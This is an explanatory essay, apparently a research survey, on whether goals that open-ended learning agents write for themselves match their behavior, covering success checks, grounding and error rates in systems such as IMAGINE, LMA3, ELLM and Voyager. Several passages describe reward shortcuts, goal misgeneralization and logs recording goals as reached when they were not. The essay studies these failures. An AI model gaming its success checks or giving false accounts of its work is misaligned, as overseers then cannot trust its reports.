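# Do the goals an open-ended agent writes for itself match what it does?

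## What is a goal label, and what would it mean for behavior to match it?

A goal label is a short text that names a goal for a learning agent, for example "slice a yellow potato". In most machine learning a person chooses the goal, but some agents generate their own goals, select one and practice it. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the word "autotelic" for these agents, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Several autotelic agents, and more recently agents that consist mainly of a large language model, write their goals in ordinary English. A label that looks like a statement of intent may still be a poor guide to the behavior that follows, because other things besides the text shape that behavior.

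### How an agent acts on a goal it wrote

Most autotelic agents learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with numerical feedback. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and a reward function returns a number, the reward. The policy is the part of the agent that picks the action. An episode is one run, from a reset of the environment to a stopping point such as a time limit. Training changes the policy so that it collects as much reward as possible over an episode. A discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1 makes late rewards count for less, so the quantity to maximize from step $t$ onward is

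$$R^{\text{tot}}_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$. In the usual setup only these numbers reach the agent. It has no access to the function that produced them, so whatever the engineer had in mind affects the policy only as far as the numbers reflect it.

An agent with many goals needs a way to tell them apart and a way to score each one. The survey by Colas and colleagues therefore defines a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact representation of the goal, often a vector computed from a sentence, and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress toward it. For goals in language, $R_g$ is typically a yes/no classifier that tests whether a state or a whole episode satisfies the constraint the sentence expresses. This classifier is the success check. A policy is goal-conditioned if it takes $z_g$ as an input alongside the state,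 which lets a single network act differently for "slice the potato" and "open the fridge".

Under this definition, the words alone are not a goal. In the survey's words, the check and the policy "both assign meaning to a goal". The check determines what counts as reaching the goal, and the policy determines what the agent does about it. The definition doesn't guarantee that these two meanings agree with each other or with the English sentence.

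LMA3, a "language model augmented" autotelic agent, shows the whole cycle in a form that is easy to follow, because everything in it is text. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, placed it in a simulated kitchen where the agent types commands and reads the results. An episode lasts 25 steps, with some 30 to 50 commands available at each, and the kitchen comes with no list of goals. One cycle goes like this:

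1. The agent writes a goal. It prompts a language model with the previous episode and up to 60 goals it has already reached, and the model returns a new, larger goal with a breakdown into two to four of the old ones. "Rearrange the yellow apple and yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard", for instance, became two pick-up goals and two placing goals.
2. It acts. The policy works through the subgoals in order and spends any remaining steps on random commands.
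3. It checks the result. The language model reads the transcript and judges whether the agent achieved the main goal and each subgoal. It also judges up to ten further descriptions that another prompt, the relabeler, has produced from the same transcript.
4. It stores the episode, together with labels and rewards, in a replay buffer, which is a memory of past experience to learn from.
5. It updates the policy. Most systems do this by adjusting a neural network on samples from the buffer. LMA3 uses something much cruder, a dictionary that maps each label to the shortest sequence of commands that has reached it so far.

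For the first 4,000 episodes, LMA3 skips the goal-writing prompt and draws its targets at random from the labels it has already collected, so every target starts out as a description of something that has already happened.

### One sentence, several uses

The same sentence can therefore enter the cycle at several points. An invented label for such a kitchen might be "put the knife in the drawer". The goal generator may output it as a target before the episode, and the policy may receive it as an input. The success check receives it along with the record of what happened. The relabeler may also write it afterwards, to describe an episode that had a different target.

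Systems differ in which of these they use. ELLM, introduced in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), rewards a game-playing agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests. The paper also considers a version whose policy never receives the suggestions, so a log could show a goal beside each action even though the policy had no access to it. IMAGINE, introduced in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), uses one language encoder for both the policy and the success check. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) counts a goal as reached when its exact words appear in the game's description of the room. The goal "the agent" therefore always counts as reached, because the description always lists the agent.

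Agents built from a pretrained language model arrange these parts differently. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), a small model writes its own task, plans, runs code, reads the output and saves a summary to a file. The task stays in the model's context, the text it processes before producing its next output, so the component that chooses the actions always has access to the label. No reward function scores the attempt, and the model isn't trained between runs, so only the saved file carries over from one run to the next.

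Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, did not even ask the agent for a task. They gave a coding assistant a body on a simulated island, started it with the word "Begin", and prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. The agents still wrote goals in their running text. In its fourth hour, one agent wrote "Today I want to do something more personal: spell my name", and then laid out 31 cubes. In that setting, a goal label is whatever sentence an observer picks out of the transcript as a statement of purpose.

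So "the agent's goal" can mean the sentence the generator produced, the condition the check rewards, the outcome the policy's behavior tends toward, or a description someone added later. In a system that works well, these coincide, and people switch between them without noticing.

### Three sets of episodes

Defining "match" more carefully requires three sets. For a label $g$, let $M_g$ contain the episodes that a competent reader would accept as achieving it, $C_g$ the episodes that the success check accepts, and $P_g$ the episodes that the policy produces when given $g$. The sets contain whole episodes rather than final snapshots because some labels concern the order of events. For example, LMA3 can handle a goal such as bringing the onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher, and a picture of the kitchen at the end would not show whether the agent did these things in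 that order.

Suppose the knife lies on the counter above a closed drawer, and the check for "put the knife in the drawer" accepts an episode as soon as the agent has picked up the knife and opened the drawer. Whoever wrote this check assumed that the agent would then put the knife in the drawer.

| What happens in the episode | Reader accepts | Check accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks up the knife, opens the drawer and lays the knife inside | yes | yes |
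| It picks up the knife, opens the drawer and goes on holding the knife | no | yes |
| It opens the drawer and sweeps the knife off the counter into it | yes | no |
| It opens the fridge | no | no |

Holding the knife over the open drawer is a false positive, an episode in $C_g$ but not in $M_g$. Sweeping the knife into the drawer is a false negative, which the check rejects because the agent never picked the knife up. These disagreements between the reader and the check don't depend on what the policy has learned. The policy's behavior can also fail to satisfy either one. Early in training, it mostly does things like opening the fridge, which the check correctly rejects.

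After training, the policy's behavior will probably satisfy the check but may still not match the reader's understanding of the label. The reward arrives when the drawer opens, so a policy that never puts the knife inside still earns the full reward. Behavior that satisfies the check without doing what the label describes is a reward shortcut. Shortcuts are possible because training moves $P_g$ toward $C_g$ and doesn't use $M_g$ directly. A reader's understanding affects training only through whoever built the check or, in LMA3, through a language model standing in for a reader.

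Policies vary from run to run, so in practice agreement is a matter of rates. Let $p_M$ be the share of the policy's episodes that a reader would accept, and $p_C$ the share that the check accepts. The episodes that both accept cancel out of the difference, which leaves

$$p_C - p_M = (\text{share of false positives}) - (\text{share of false negatives}).$$

The two kinds of error can cancel out in the reported success rate. Suppose the knife ends up in the drawer in 70 of 100 episodes, and the check rejects 15 of those and accepts 15 of the other 30. The reported success rate is 70%, which matches the true rate, but 30 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. An agent that learns from those verdicts is rewarded for 15 failures and gets no reward for 15 successes.

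$M_g$ is the least definite of the three sets. It can be unclear which knife a label refers to if there are two, or whether it counts if the agent puts the knife in and takes it out again. LMA3 generated labels such as "waste food", and two competent readers could easily disagree about whether a burnt potato qualifies. So some apparent mismatches between label and behavior are really disagreements about what the label means.

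### Reaching a goal and pursuing it

Outcome match means that the policy's episodes fall within $M_g$, so its behavior makes the label true as a competent reader understands it. It does not establish whether the policy was in any sense trying to make the label true.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the gap with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A mouse looking for cheese on a three-square grid does adapt. It goes right when the cheese is usually on the right, but goes left if experimenters move the cheese there and the mouse learns of this. The paper proposes such adaptation as a "test for goal-directed influence". Applied to labels, this gives a second notion, pursuit match, in which the policy adjusts its actions to make the label true when circumstances change.

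Two policies can put a knife in a drawer equally reliably in a familiar kitchen but behave differently when the knife is moved to a chair. A policy that replays a fixed series of commands will fail, while one that locates the knife and carries it to the drawer will still succeed. LMA3's dictionary holds policies of the first kind, which work because its kitchen resets to the same state every time. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues state that robustness and generalization were not their concern. A label in that dictionary can therefore accurately describe an outcome without giving any reason to expect that the agent would fetch the knife from a chair.

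Besides moving things around, we can test whether an agent is pursuing an outcome by guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the agent would still act the same way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) roughly defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

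In a kitchen, for example, a policy labeled "put the knife in the drawer" might clear the counter by sweeping everything on it into the drawer. The knife goes in with the rest, so a reader accepts the label. But the policy would have swept the counter even if the knife had already been in the drawer, so its behavior matches the label in outcome but not in pursuit. A policy can also match in pursuit but not in outcome, as when it pulls at a jammed drawer, tries the next one and runs out of time.

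The definition also counts useful steps toward a goal as intended. Ward and colleagues give the example of a coffee-fetching robot that intentionally acquires the beans and operates the machine. So if an agent does put knives away, "open the drawer" is also a correct label, and "tidy the kitchen" might be too. Several labels can fit one pursuit at different levels, and a label that names only a step is incomplete but not false.

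Both tests need care when applied to trained policies. Kenton and colleagues point out that most reinforcement-learning policies are frozen after training and would not adapt if their actions began to have different effects. If the command for "open" suddenly closed drawers, the policy would keep issuing it. On their definition, the training process counts as an agent, but the learned policy by itself generally does not. A claim of pursuit match therefore has to specify which changes it covers. Adapting to a knife in a new place, which the policy can observe, is a much weaker requirement than adapting to altered physics.

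Failures are also hard to interpret. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioral test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences, but only for an agent that is robustly optimal and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. Real policies are seldom robustly optimal, so one that fails to reach the knife on the chair may be pursuing something else or may lack the skill.

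### Why people read the labels, and where the link can break

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent's score on a known task shows how well it is doing. An autotelic agent has no such task, and its range of possible behaviors can become too large for an experimenter to list in advance. LMA3 accumulated around 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes. Cloos and colleagues ran thirteen agents for thirty hours each in their main experiment, or 390 hours in total. Reading a list of goal descriptions is much quicker than watching all that activity.

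Goal labels also seem to offer information that behavior does not. Cloos and colleagues consider their position more privileged than that of an ethologist, a scientist who watches animals, because their agent reasons in English. They can therefore study how it "declares goals for itself" beyond what its actions would reveal. Labels are also convenient for giving instructions. Du and colleagues note that people without technical training can easily express goals in language, and that such goals can be more abstract than a target position or image. If the labels are sound, people can use the same vocabulary to find out what an agent does and to tell it what to do next.

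Whether behavior matches a goal label depends on several components, any of which can fail. If grounding, the link between words and the objects they refer to, is wrong, the agent may put away a fork while every part of the system records a knife. This link often includes a captioner, which turns events into sentences that the rest of the system relies on. Even when the words refer to the right objects, the success check may accept failed episodes or reject successful ones. A relabeler may give an episode a description that is false, or one that is true but misses the point of the episode.

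The last place a mismatch can arise is the policy, which may ignore the label or learn something that coincides with it only under training conditions. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing agent that could still get through new levels but no longer pursued the goal of collecting the coins.

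## How does an agent learn what the words of a goal refer to, and where does it go wrong?

The words in a goal can get their meaning in two ways. IMAGINE learns what words refer to from scratch, using sentences that describe the agent's own behavior. ELLM relies on models already trained on large amounts of text and connects them to a game through captions. Both produce goals that any English speaker can read, but in both a word can end up referring to something other than what the reader expects.

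### Learning words from a partner's descriptions

IMAGINE controls a gripper in a two-dimensional world called Playground. Each scene contains three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies (food and water). The agent can move, grasp objects, and bring supplies to other objects. Animals grow when given either supply, plants grow only when given water, and furniture never grows.

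Instead of images, the agent receives a list of numbers for each object, giving its type, position, color, size and whether the gripper holds it. Colas and colleagues thereby spared the agent from having to recognize a dog in an image, but it still has to learn that the word "dog" goes with a particular entry in the list. Category words are harder, because nothing in the list marks a cactus as a plant. The agent has to work out what "plant" means from the objects that the word accompanies.

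The words come from a simulated social partner, a hard-coded function that takes the final state of an episode and returns every true description from a fixed set, such as "you grasp red cat". The agent drops the "you" and keeps "grasp red cat" as a goal. It assumes that any known goal the partner left out was not achieved, so each episode supplies positive and negative examples. A classifier learns from these examples to check whether a goal was achieved. A small network, the language encoder, turns each sentence into a vector of 100 numbers. It learns together with the classifier, so the vector comes to hold whatever helps separate episodes where the sentence is true from those where it is false.

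The check examines one object at a time:

$$\mathcal{R}(s,g)=\mathrm{OR}\big[f(s_1\odot\alpha_g),\; f(s_2\odot\alpha_g),\; f(s_3\odot\alpha_g)\big]$$

Here $s_i$ holds the numbers describing the agent's body and object $i$, and $\alpha_g$ is a vector of weights between 0 and 1 computed from the goal sentence. The operation $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the same network $f$ is applied to each object. The scene passes if at least one object passes.

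The learned weights give some idea of what the words came to mean. For "dog", they suppress the dog entry and let the other types through, so the signal is near zero for a dog but not for any other object. In this check, "dog" therefore means roughly "none of the other types", which gives correct answers in a world with a fixed list of types but isn't what an English speaker means by the word. For "grow", the weights pick out the change in the object's size since the start of the episode.

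The agent can learn from much less description than this. When the partner was present for only a random tenth of the episodes, agents that invented goals did as well on new goals as agents that always had a partner but invented none. They did significantly better than those agents when the partner was present for the first tenth of training and then left for good.

### Inventing goals by swapping words

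The partner describes only some of the 256 goals that are achievable in Playground. The agent invents more goals with a rule that works purely on text. The rule finds pairs of known goals that differ in exactly one word and records the two differing words as interchangeable. For example, it records "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable because the agent knows both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion". It then uses the known sentences as templates and replaces each word with every recorded equivalent, so "grasp green tree" yields "grow green tree". The rule discards sentences that the agent already knows, and the agent draws its targets with equal probability from the known goals and the invented ones.

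The test for whether two words are equivalent is loose, because they only have to fill the same slot in one pair of otherwise identical sentences. For example, "grasp any lion" and "grasp red lion" make "any" and "red" equivalent, which turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing".

Once the agent knows every goal that the partner can describe, the rule produces 136 new sentences. Of these, 56 are achievable goals that Colas and colleagues had held out for testing, 12 are ungrammatical, and 68 are readable but unachievable under the rules of Playground. Colas and colleagues report the achievable share as 0.45, which matches their counts if the ungrammatical sentences are left out. With those included, the share is 0.41. Either way, more than half of the goals this agent writes for itself are unachievable.

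Some of those rejections are due only to wording. "Go left top" is on the unachievable list because the environment's grammar contains only "go top left", though a competent reader would say that an agent in the top left corner had achieved both. But most of the list is sentences like "grow any sofa", which no behavior in Playground can make true.

Bad goals can make inventing goals less useful. In one variant, Colas and colleagues added a random string of words for each invented goal that lay outside the held-out set. These agents did not do statistically significantly better on new goals than agents that invented nothing. For future work, Colas and colleagues suggest training several success checks and discarding the goals on which they disagree, since the checks would have no common interpretation of a meaningless sentence.

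### Plants that need water and lamps that cannot grow

The partner talks about growing animals but never about growing plants. When the agent first tries "grow" with a plant, it brings food or water with equal probability, as it would for an animal. This guess is reasonable but fails about half of the time.

Once the agent starts setting itself goals about growing plants, its policy slowly shifts toward bringing water, because the check accepts an episode only when the agent has done so. Nobody told the agent that plants and animals differ. The correction was possible because the check and the policy had learned different things from the word "grow". The policy had learned to carry a supply to the object, which was partly wrong for plants. The check had learned to test for an increase in size, which works as well for a cactus as for a cow. Across the 64 held-out goals, 44 of which concern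 growing plants, the average success rate was 0.76 for agents that invented goals and 0.51 for agents that did not.

"Grow red lamp" arises from the same rule. The partner arranges the scene to suit whatever goal the agent chooses, so it places a red lamp and a supply in the room, and the agent carries the supply to the lamp. Colas and colleagues compare this to a child who tries to feed a doll. The invented labels seem to cause the behavior. Agents that invented impossible goals carried food and water to inanimate objects more often than agents that could not invent goals. In a control condition, agents could invent only goals from the held-out set, all achievable, and they did not show this increase.

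The lamp never grows, so a correct success check rejects every attempt and the rewards don't help the policy improve. With the plant, the check could tell good attempts from bad ones when the agent acted on its first interpretation. An observer who reads "grow red lamp" in the log still gets a fair idea of what the agent is about to do, but can't tell from the label that the goal is impossible.

### Phrases and words the agent has never met

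The plant case depends on the check giving sensible results for a sentence that was not in its training data. Colas and colleagues held out five kinds of goals from training to test how well the check generalizes.

| What is new | Example | Goals held out | What the check has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A color with an object | "grasp red tree" | 4 | Combine two known words |
| The object's name | "grasp any flower" | 8 | Interpret a word it has never received |
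| A verb with a category | "grasp any animal" | 4 | Combine a known verb with a category it met only in "grow" goals |
| A verb with an object | "grasp any fly" | 4 | Combine a known verb with an object it met only in "grow" goals |
| A verb with other physics | "grow any plant" | 44 | Recognize growth in a kind of object it has never had described as growing |

They scored the check with the F1 measure, which in terms of false positives and false negatives is

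$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct acceptances. In a separate experiment on 50,000 recorded episodes, the check scored 0.98 on the goals it had trained on and 0.64 on the held-out goals, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the second figure. A score of 0.98 corresponds to about 4 errors for every 100 correct acceptances. A score of 0.64 corresponds to about 112.

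Colas and colleagues plot the scores by kind of goal and describe the check as generalizing well on four of the five, with "flower" as the exception. Flowers appeared in the scenes and the agent could grasp them, but the partner never used the word. For "grasp red flower", the check can at least use the word "red". For "grasp any flower", it would have to identify the flower by elimination, as the one object whose name it hadn't learned, and it failed to do so. The word-swap rule couldn't help because it can only rearrange words it has already received.

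The check did only relatively well on the other goals. If the 0.64 is a plain average over the 64 held-out goals, and all eight flower goals scored zero, the other 56 would average only 0.73. Colas and colleagues also warn that they computed the scores for each kind of goal on episodes from a different policy, so these scores may not reflect how good the check was while the agent was learning.

A companion paper, *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (Karch, Colas and colleagues, 2020), reports better scores. It restricted the goals to grasping and reached 0.94 on held-out goals about one object. For goals that relate two objects, such as grasping something that was initially to the right of a dog, each copy of the network examined a pair of objects, and the score was 0.97. The test goals differ from IMAGINE's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that "grasp" is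 easy to ground because one entry in the object's list already records whether the gripper holds it, whereas "grow" requires a comparison across time.

### Matching captions to suggestions

ELLM's agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, without a partner and without having to learn English. At each step, one captioner describes the agent's surroundings, inventory and health. A language model (Codex, in these experiments) receives this description and a list of permitted verbs, and suggests goals such as "chop tree". After the agent acts, a second captioner describes what it has just done, and the reward depends on how similar that description is to the suggested goals.

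To measure similarity, Du and colleagues pass both texts through SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a sentence into a vector $E(\cdot)$ in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. For a caption $c$ and a goal $g$, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\Delta(c,g)=\frac{E(c)\cdot E(g)}{\lVert E(c)\rVert\,\lVert E(g)\rVert}$$

When the language model has suggested $k$ goals, the best match counts:

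$$r=\begin{cases}\Delta^{\max} & \text{if } \Delta^{\max}>T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\quad \Delta^{\max}=\max_{i=1\dots k}\Delta(c,g^i)$$

The engineer chooses the threshold $T$. The agent is rewarded for each goal only once per episode, because otherwise it learns to repeat a few easy goals.

Both inputs to this formula are text. The game affects the result only through the caption, so what "mine stone" refers to depends on what makes the captioner produce those words. In the main experiments, a program with direct access to the simulator builds the caption from the name of the action. Du and colleagues count an action as a success if the agent attempted it in front of the right kind of object. An agent that issues "mine stone" while facing a stone, but has no pickaxe, can therefore earn the reward without getting any stone. The system uses "mine stone" to name an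 attempt, though a reader would take it to mean getting the stone.

### What the reward selects

Du and colleagues sorted the suggested goals, and the goals that actually earned a reward, into four groups.

| | Examples | Share of suggested goals | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "chop tree", "attack skeleton" | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation | "make crafting table" without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
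| Against common sense | "mine grass", "attack plant" | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | "make path", "place lava" | 5.0% | 0% |

Goals that violate common sense make up twice as large a share of rewards as of suggestions. This is partly because other bad suggestions drop out. An agent can't collect a reward for drinking water when there is none nearby, or for an action that the game doesn't have. But this explains only a small part of the increase. With those suggestions removed, senseless ones make up 20% of the rest, yet they earned 32% of the rewards. This suggests that a senseless suggestion was nearly twice as likely as a sensible one to end in a reward.

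These percentages measure whether the goals are worth having, not whether their labels are accurate. An agent that attacks a plant under the label "attack plant" is doing what the label describes, even if the goal is not worth having. In the "mine stone" case, the goal is sensible but its label misleads the reader about what happened.

The goals an agent is rewarded for depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. The standard prompt included two worked examples containing seven different suggestions. Six of the ten kinds of sensible actions for which the agent earned rewards were among those seven, so part of what looks like the language model's common sense came from the people who wrote the examples. Du and colleagues also tried a prompt with only two example suggestions and nine explicit instructions, one of which forbade suggestions that were "not possible or not desirable". The share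 of good suggestions fell to 34.1%, and 54.8% of the rewarded goals went against common sense. The agents still explored about as well as before, so their exploration scores alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

A language model's judgments about which goals are sensible can also differ from people's. Du and colleagues ran ELLM in a second environment, a simulated house in which a robot puts misplaced objects where they belong. The language model answers yes or no when asked whether an object belongs in a place. It recognized between 50% and 87.5% of the correct places, depending on the room, as defined by a mapping that the environment's designers had collected from crowdworkers. Some of the supposed errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living room table.

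### When the captions come from a trained model

A program that reads the simulator's internal state works only in simulation, so Du and colleagues trained a captioner on 847 human-written descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. It produces full sentences, such as "You collected a sapling from the ground", instead of "chop grass". These sentences resemble the suggested goals less closely, so Du and colleagues lowered the threshold $T$ to 0.5.

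They then took episodes from a skilled agent, with between 27 and 100 examples per achievement. For each achievement the agent had unlocked, they computed the probability that the reward function would detect each achievement on the list. The average false negative rate was 11%, but the errors were very uneven across achievements. The system missed "chop grass" every time. In Crafter, a player obtains a sapling by chopping grass, and the people who wrote the captions mentioned the sapling but not the chopping. The captions were true, but the similarity measure did not connect them to the goal.

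False positives were common, especially between goals that shared a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". When the agent chopped a tree, the reward function was likely to detect both "chop tree" and "chop grass". With this captioner, chopping grass never counted as "chop grass", so anyone who learned the label's meaning from the rewarded episodes would conclude that it refers to trees.

Even so, ELLM's exploration declined only moderately with the learned captioner, and Du and colleagues describe the method as robust to it, based on three training runs. That description seems reasonable for their purpose, because they scored an agent by how many different achievements it unlocked. This score doesn't depend on the label's accuracy, so a reward for the wrong achievement can still teach the agent something that counts.

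The damage is greater when an agent has to do the specific thing that the words describe. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) examined reward models that use cosine similarity to score an agent's behavior against an instruction. The models still gave high rewards when the researchers altered pairs of behavior and instruction so that they no longer matched. The researchers also simulated such errors in training. Agents that received false positive rewards learned more slowly than an agent rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar states. The study concluded that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

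A person who gives an agent an instruction can correct a misunderstanding. Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, trained a simulated robot to accept corrections in the middle of an episode. A simulated instructor asks for "the cube" when there are two, the robot reaches for the red one, and the instructor adds "actually, the green". The robot then has to act on both the original instruction and the correction. The instructor can correct the robot because it knows which cube it meant. An agent that writes "grasp the cube" for itself has no instructor with a particular cube in mind. In a system like IMAGINE, grasping either cube satisfies the check, so the ambiguity never shows up as an error. It matters only to an observer who assumes that the label refers to one particular cube.

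### Have newer models reduced these errors?

Current language models understand English far better than the encoders in IMAGINE and ELLM, and would probably not confuse "chop tree" with "chop grass" because of the shared verb. But knowing what a word usually means is different from knowing what it refers to in a particular environment, and recent work still finds errors in the latter.

*ACCORD* (2026) examines these errors in detail, using a sample of 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, from each of two benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in text, and in AppWorld the agent operates nine everyday applications. For every failed action that was meant to change something, the study recorded whether the agent already had the information needed to carry it out correctly. In one recurring pattern, the agent had never looked for that information. Asked to delete a payment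 card across applications, it deleted the card in one and assumed that no other application stored a card. The model presumably understood every word of the request but guessed wrongly which applications it covered. A log that read "deleted the card everywhere" would be false, and no reader could tell from the text.

Other systems replace the caption with a model that judges success from video. *VLAW* (2026), which trains robot policies, fine-tunes Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, to judge each attempt from 16 frames. When the researchers asked it for a yes or no, it accepted too many failures. They then accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and false positives fell considerably on 40 attempts they had labeled by hand. This cutoff resembles the threshold in ELLM. It reduces wrong acceptances whatever their cause, but it doesn't change what the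 model takes the instruction to refer to.

A third approach, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), learns the meaning of basic statements about the environment from a dataset in which each statement is labeled true or false. It then combines the statements in a formal language to define rewards for longer tasks. Large language models such as o3 can translate an English description into that language without any knowledge of the environment. Errors are easier to trace because the translation and the basic statements can fail separately. However, someone must supply the labels, as IMAGINE's partner did, and the paper cautions that the agent can still behave harmfully if it interprets language differently from what people intend.

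*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that more detailed specifications do not necessarily improve grounding. ELLM's results with a longer prompt are consistent with this, although Du and colleagues changed the number of examples along with the instructions.

*What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), an audit of research on agents that act in physical or simulated environments, argues that neither a higher success rate nor readable text in the middle of a system shows that the words are better grounded. The higher success rate might have another cause. To credit language with an improvement, researchers have to run a comparison that tests the role they claim for it. Colas and colleagues ran one for IMAGINE. When they replaced the invented goals with random sequences of words, the improvement on held-out goals disappeared, so it depended on the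 content of the sentences, not just the presence of extra text.

The failures in *ACCORD* and *VLAW* both come from tasks that people set, so they don't show how often current models make the same errors with goals they write themselves. Models might make fewer errors with their own goals, because they can choose goals that fit what they have already observed. But they might also make more, because a model can write a goal such as "delete the card everywhere" based on an unchecked assumption and then act on the same assumption. Its goal, behavior and final report would then agree with one another but be wrong about the applications.

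## How often does the agent's own success check accept a goal that was not reached?

An agent that writes its own goals also needs a way to check whether it reached them, because engineers can't write scoring rules for goals that don't exist yet. Several systems use pretrained models for this, either to judge the episode directly or to write a program that judges it. For someone reading goal labels, false positives are more serious than false negatives, because each one records a goal as reached when it was not. The number of false positives in a log depends on how often the agent's attempts fail and how often the check accepts a failed attempt.

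### What a check has to go on

LMA3's language model checks a transcript and must say whether the agent reached each goal and, if so, at which step. Colas and colleagues included worked examples to show the model how strict to be. In these examples, the answer is no for "cook a potato" because the player only sliced the potato, and for "cook an omelet" because the game has no omelets.

This setting suits a model that reads text, because every event in the kitchen is described in words. The remaining mistakes are reading errors, such as losing count or mixing up the order of events. Even the worked examples contain one. In the reasoning for "find a knife and cut a potato with it", the cut is at step 84, but in the transcript it is at step 85.

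The success check in Voyager, a Minecraft agent (Wang, Xie and colleagues, *Voyager*, 2023), has less information to use. One GPT-4 prompt proposes tasks and another writes programs to carry them out. A separate GPT-4 instance, the critic, then receives the task and the agent's current state and decides whether the program succeeded. The state includes the agent's health, position and inventory, along with nearby blocks and creatures. The critic can easily confirm that the agent crafted a stone shovel, because the shovel appears in the inventory. A fight with a zombie is probably harder to confirm, because a list of what is nearby afterward doesn't record what happened to the zombie. *VoyagerVision* (2025), an extension of the system, points out that Wang and colleagues designed Voyager around a text-only model, so the critic cannot look at what the agent built.

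If the critic accepts, Voyager adds the program to a library, indexed by a description of what it does, and retrieves it later for similar tasks. When the critic accepts wrongly, Voyager stores the program under a description that doesn't fit it. Wang and colleagues measured exploration by counting the distinct items the agent obtained, 63 in 160 rounds of prompting. Like ELLM's exploration score, that count doesn't depend on whether the labels are accurate, so it doesn't measure how often the critic is wrong.

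A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can judge an episode from video. This can work in commercial games, where a program usually can't read the internal state, and for goals that depend on how something looks. But the model can miss whatever happens off screen or between the frames it receives, and it has to recognize objects before it can judge what happened to them.

A program that reads the simulator's state has exact positions and contacts, so it doesn't have to recognize anything. However, it tests only the condition written into it, and a condition written by a language model may be looser or stricter than the sentence describing the goal. Some goals are also hard to express as a condition. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of arranging boxes to resemble an elephant.

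### The audit of LMA3

Colas and colleagues compared LMA3's check with human judgments on 100 episodes. According to the human labels, the agent had achieved the goal in 56 of them and failed in 44. The check was wrong about 9% of the successes and 9% of the failures. The paper gives only these rates, but with groups of this size they correspond to the following counts:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
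|---|---|---|
| Agent achieved the goal (56) | 51 | 5 |
| Agent did not achieve it (44) | 4 | 40 |

The false positive rate therefore rests on four episodes, and the uncertainty is large. For small samples like this one, a standard choice is the Wilson interval. With $k$ errors in $n$ cases, $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

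For the check's 4 errors on 44 failures, the interval is 3.6% to 21.2%, so the audit is compatible with a check that accepts anywhere from about one failure in 28 to about one in five. For its 5 errors on 56 successes, the interval is about 4% to 19%.

The interval also assumes that the 100 episodes are typical of what the agent does, and the paper doesn't describe how Colas and colleagues chose them. This could matter a lot, because some of LMA3's labels are harder to check than others. For "slice a yellow potato", the model has to find one line in the transcript. For "use the oven for the second time", it has to count, and for "waste food", it has to decide what qualifies as waste. If the audited labels were mostly simple, the check would appear more accurate than it is on harder ones.

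The model was a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on 25-step transcripts, so 9% isn't a good estimate for current systems. The figure is still useful for working out how errors at that rate would affect a log of achieved goals.

### When most attempts fail

Let $s$ be the share of attempts that really succeed, $\alpha$ the false positive rate (the share of failures that the check accepts) and $\beta$ the false negative rate (the share of successes that it rejects). Among all the attempts that the check accepts, the share that really succeeded is

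$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{s\,(1-\beta)}{s\,(1-\beta)+(1-s)\,\alpha}$$

The table applies this formula with both error rates at 9%. Its last column repeats the calculation at each end of the interval for $\alpha$.

| Attempts that succeed | Success rate according to the check | Accepted labels that are true | Range if $\alpha$ is between 3.6% and 21.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 55% | 93% | 85–97% |
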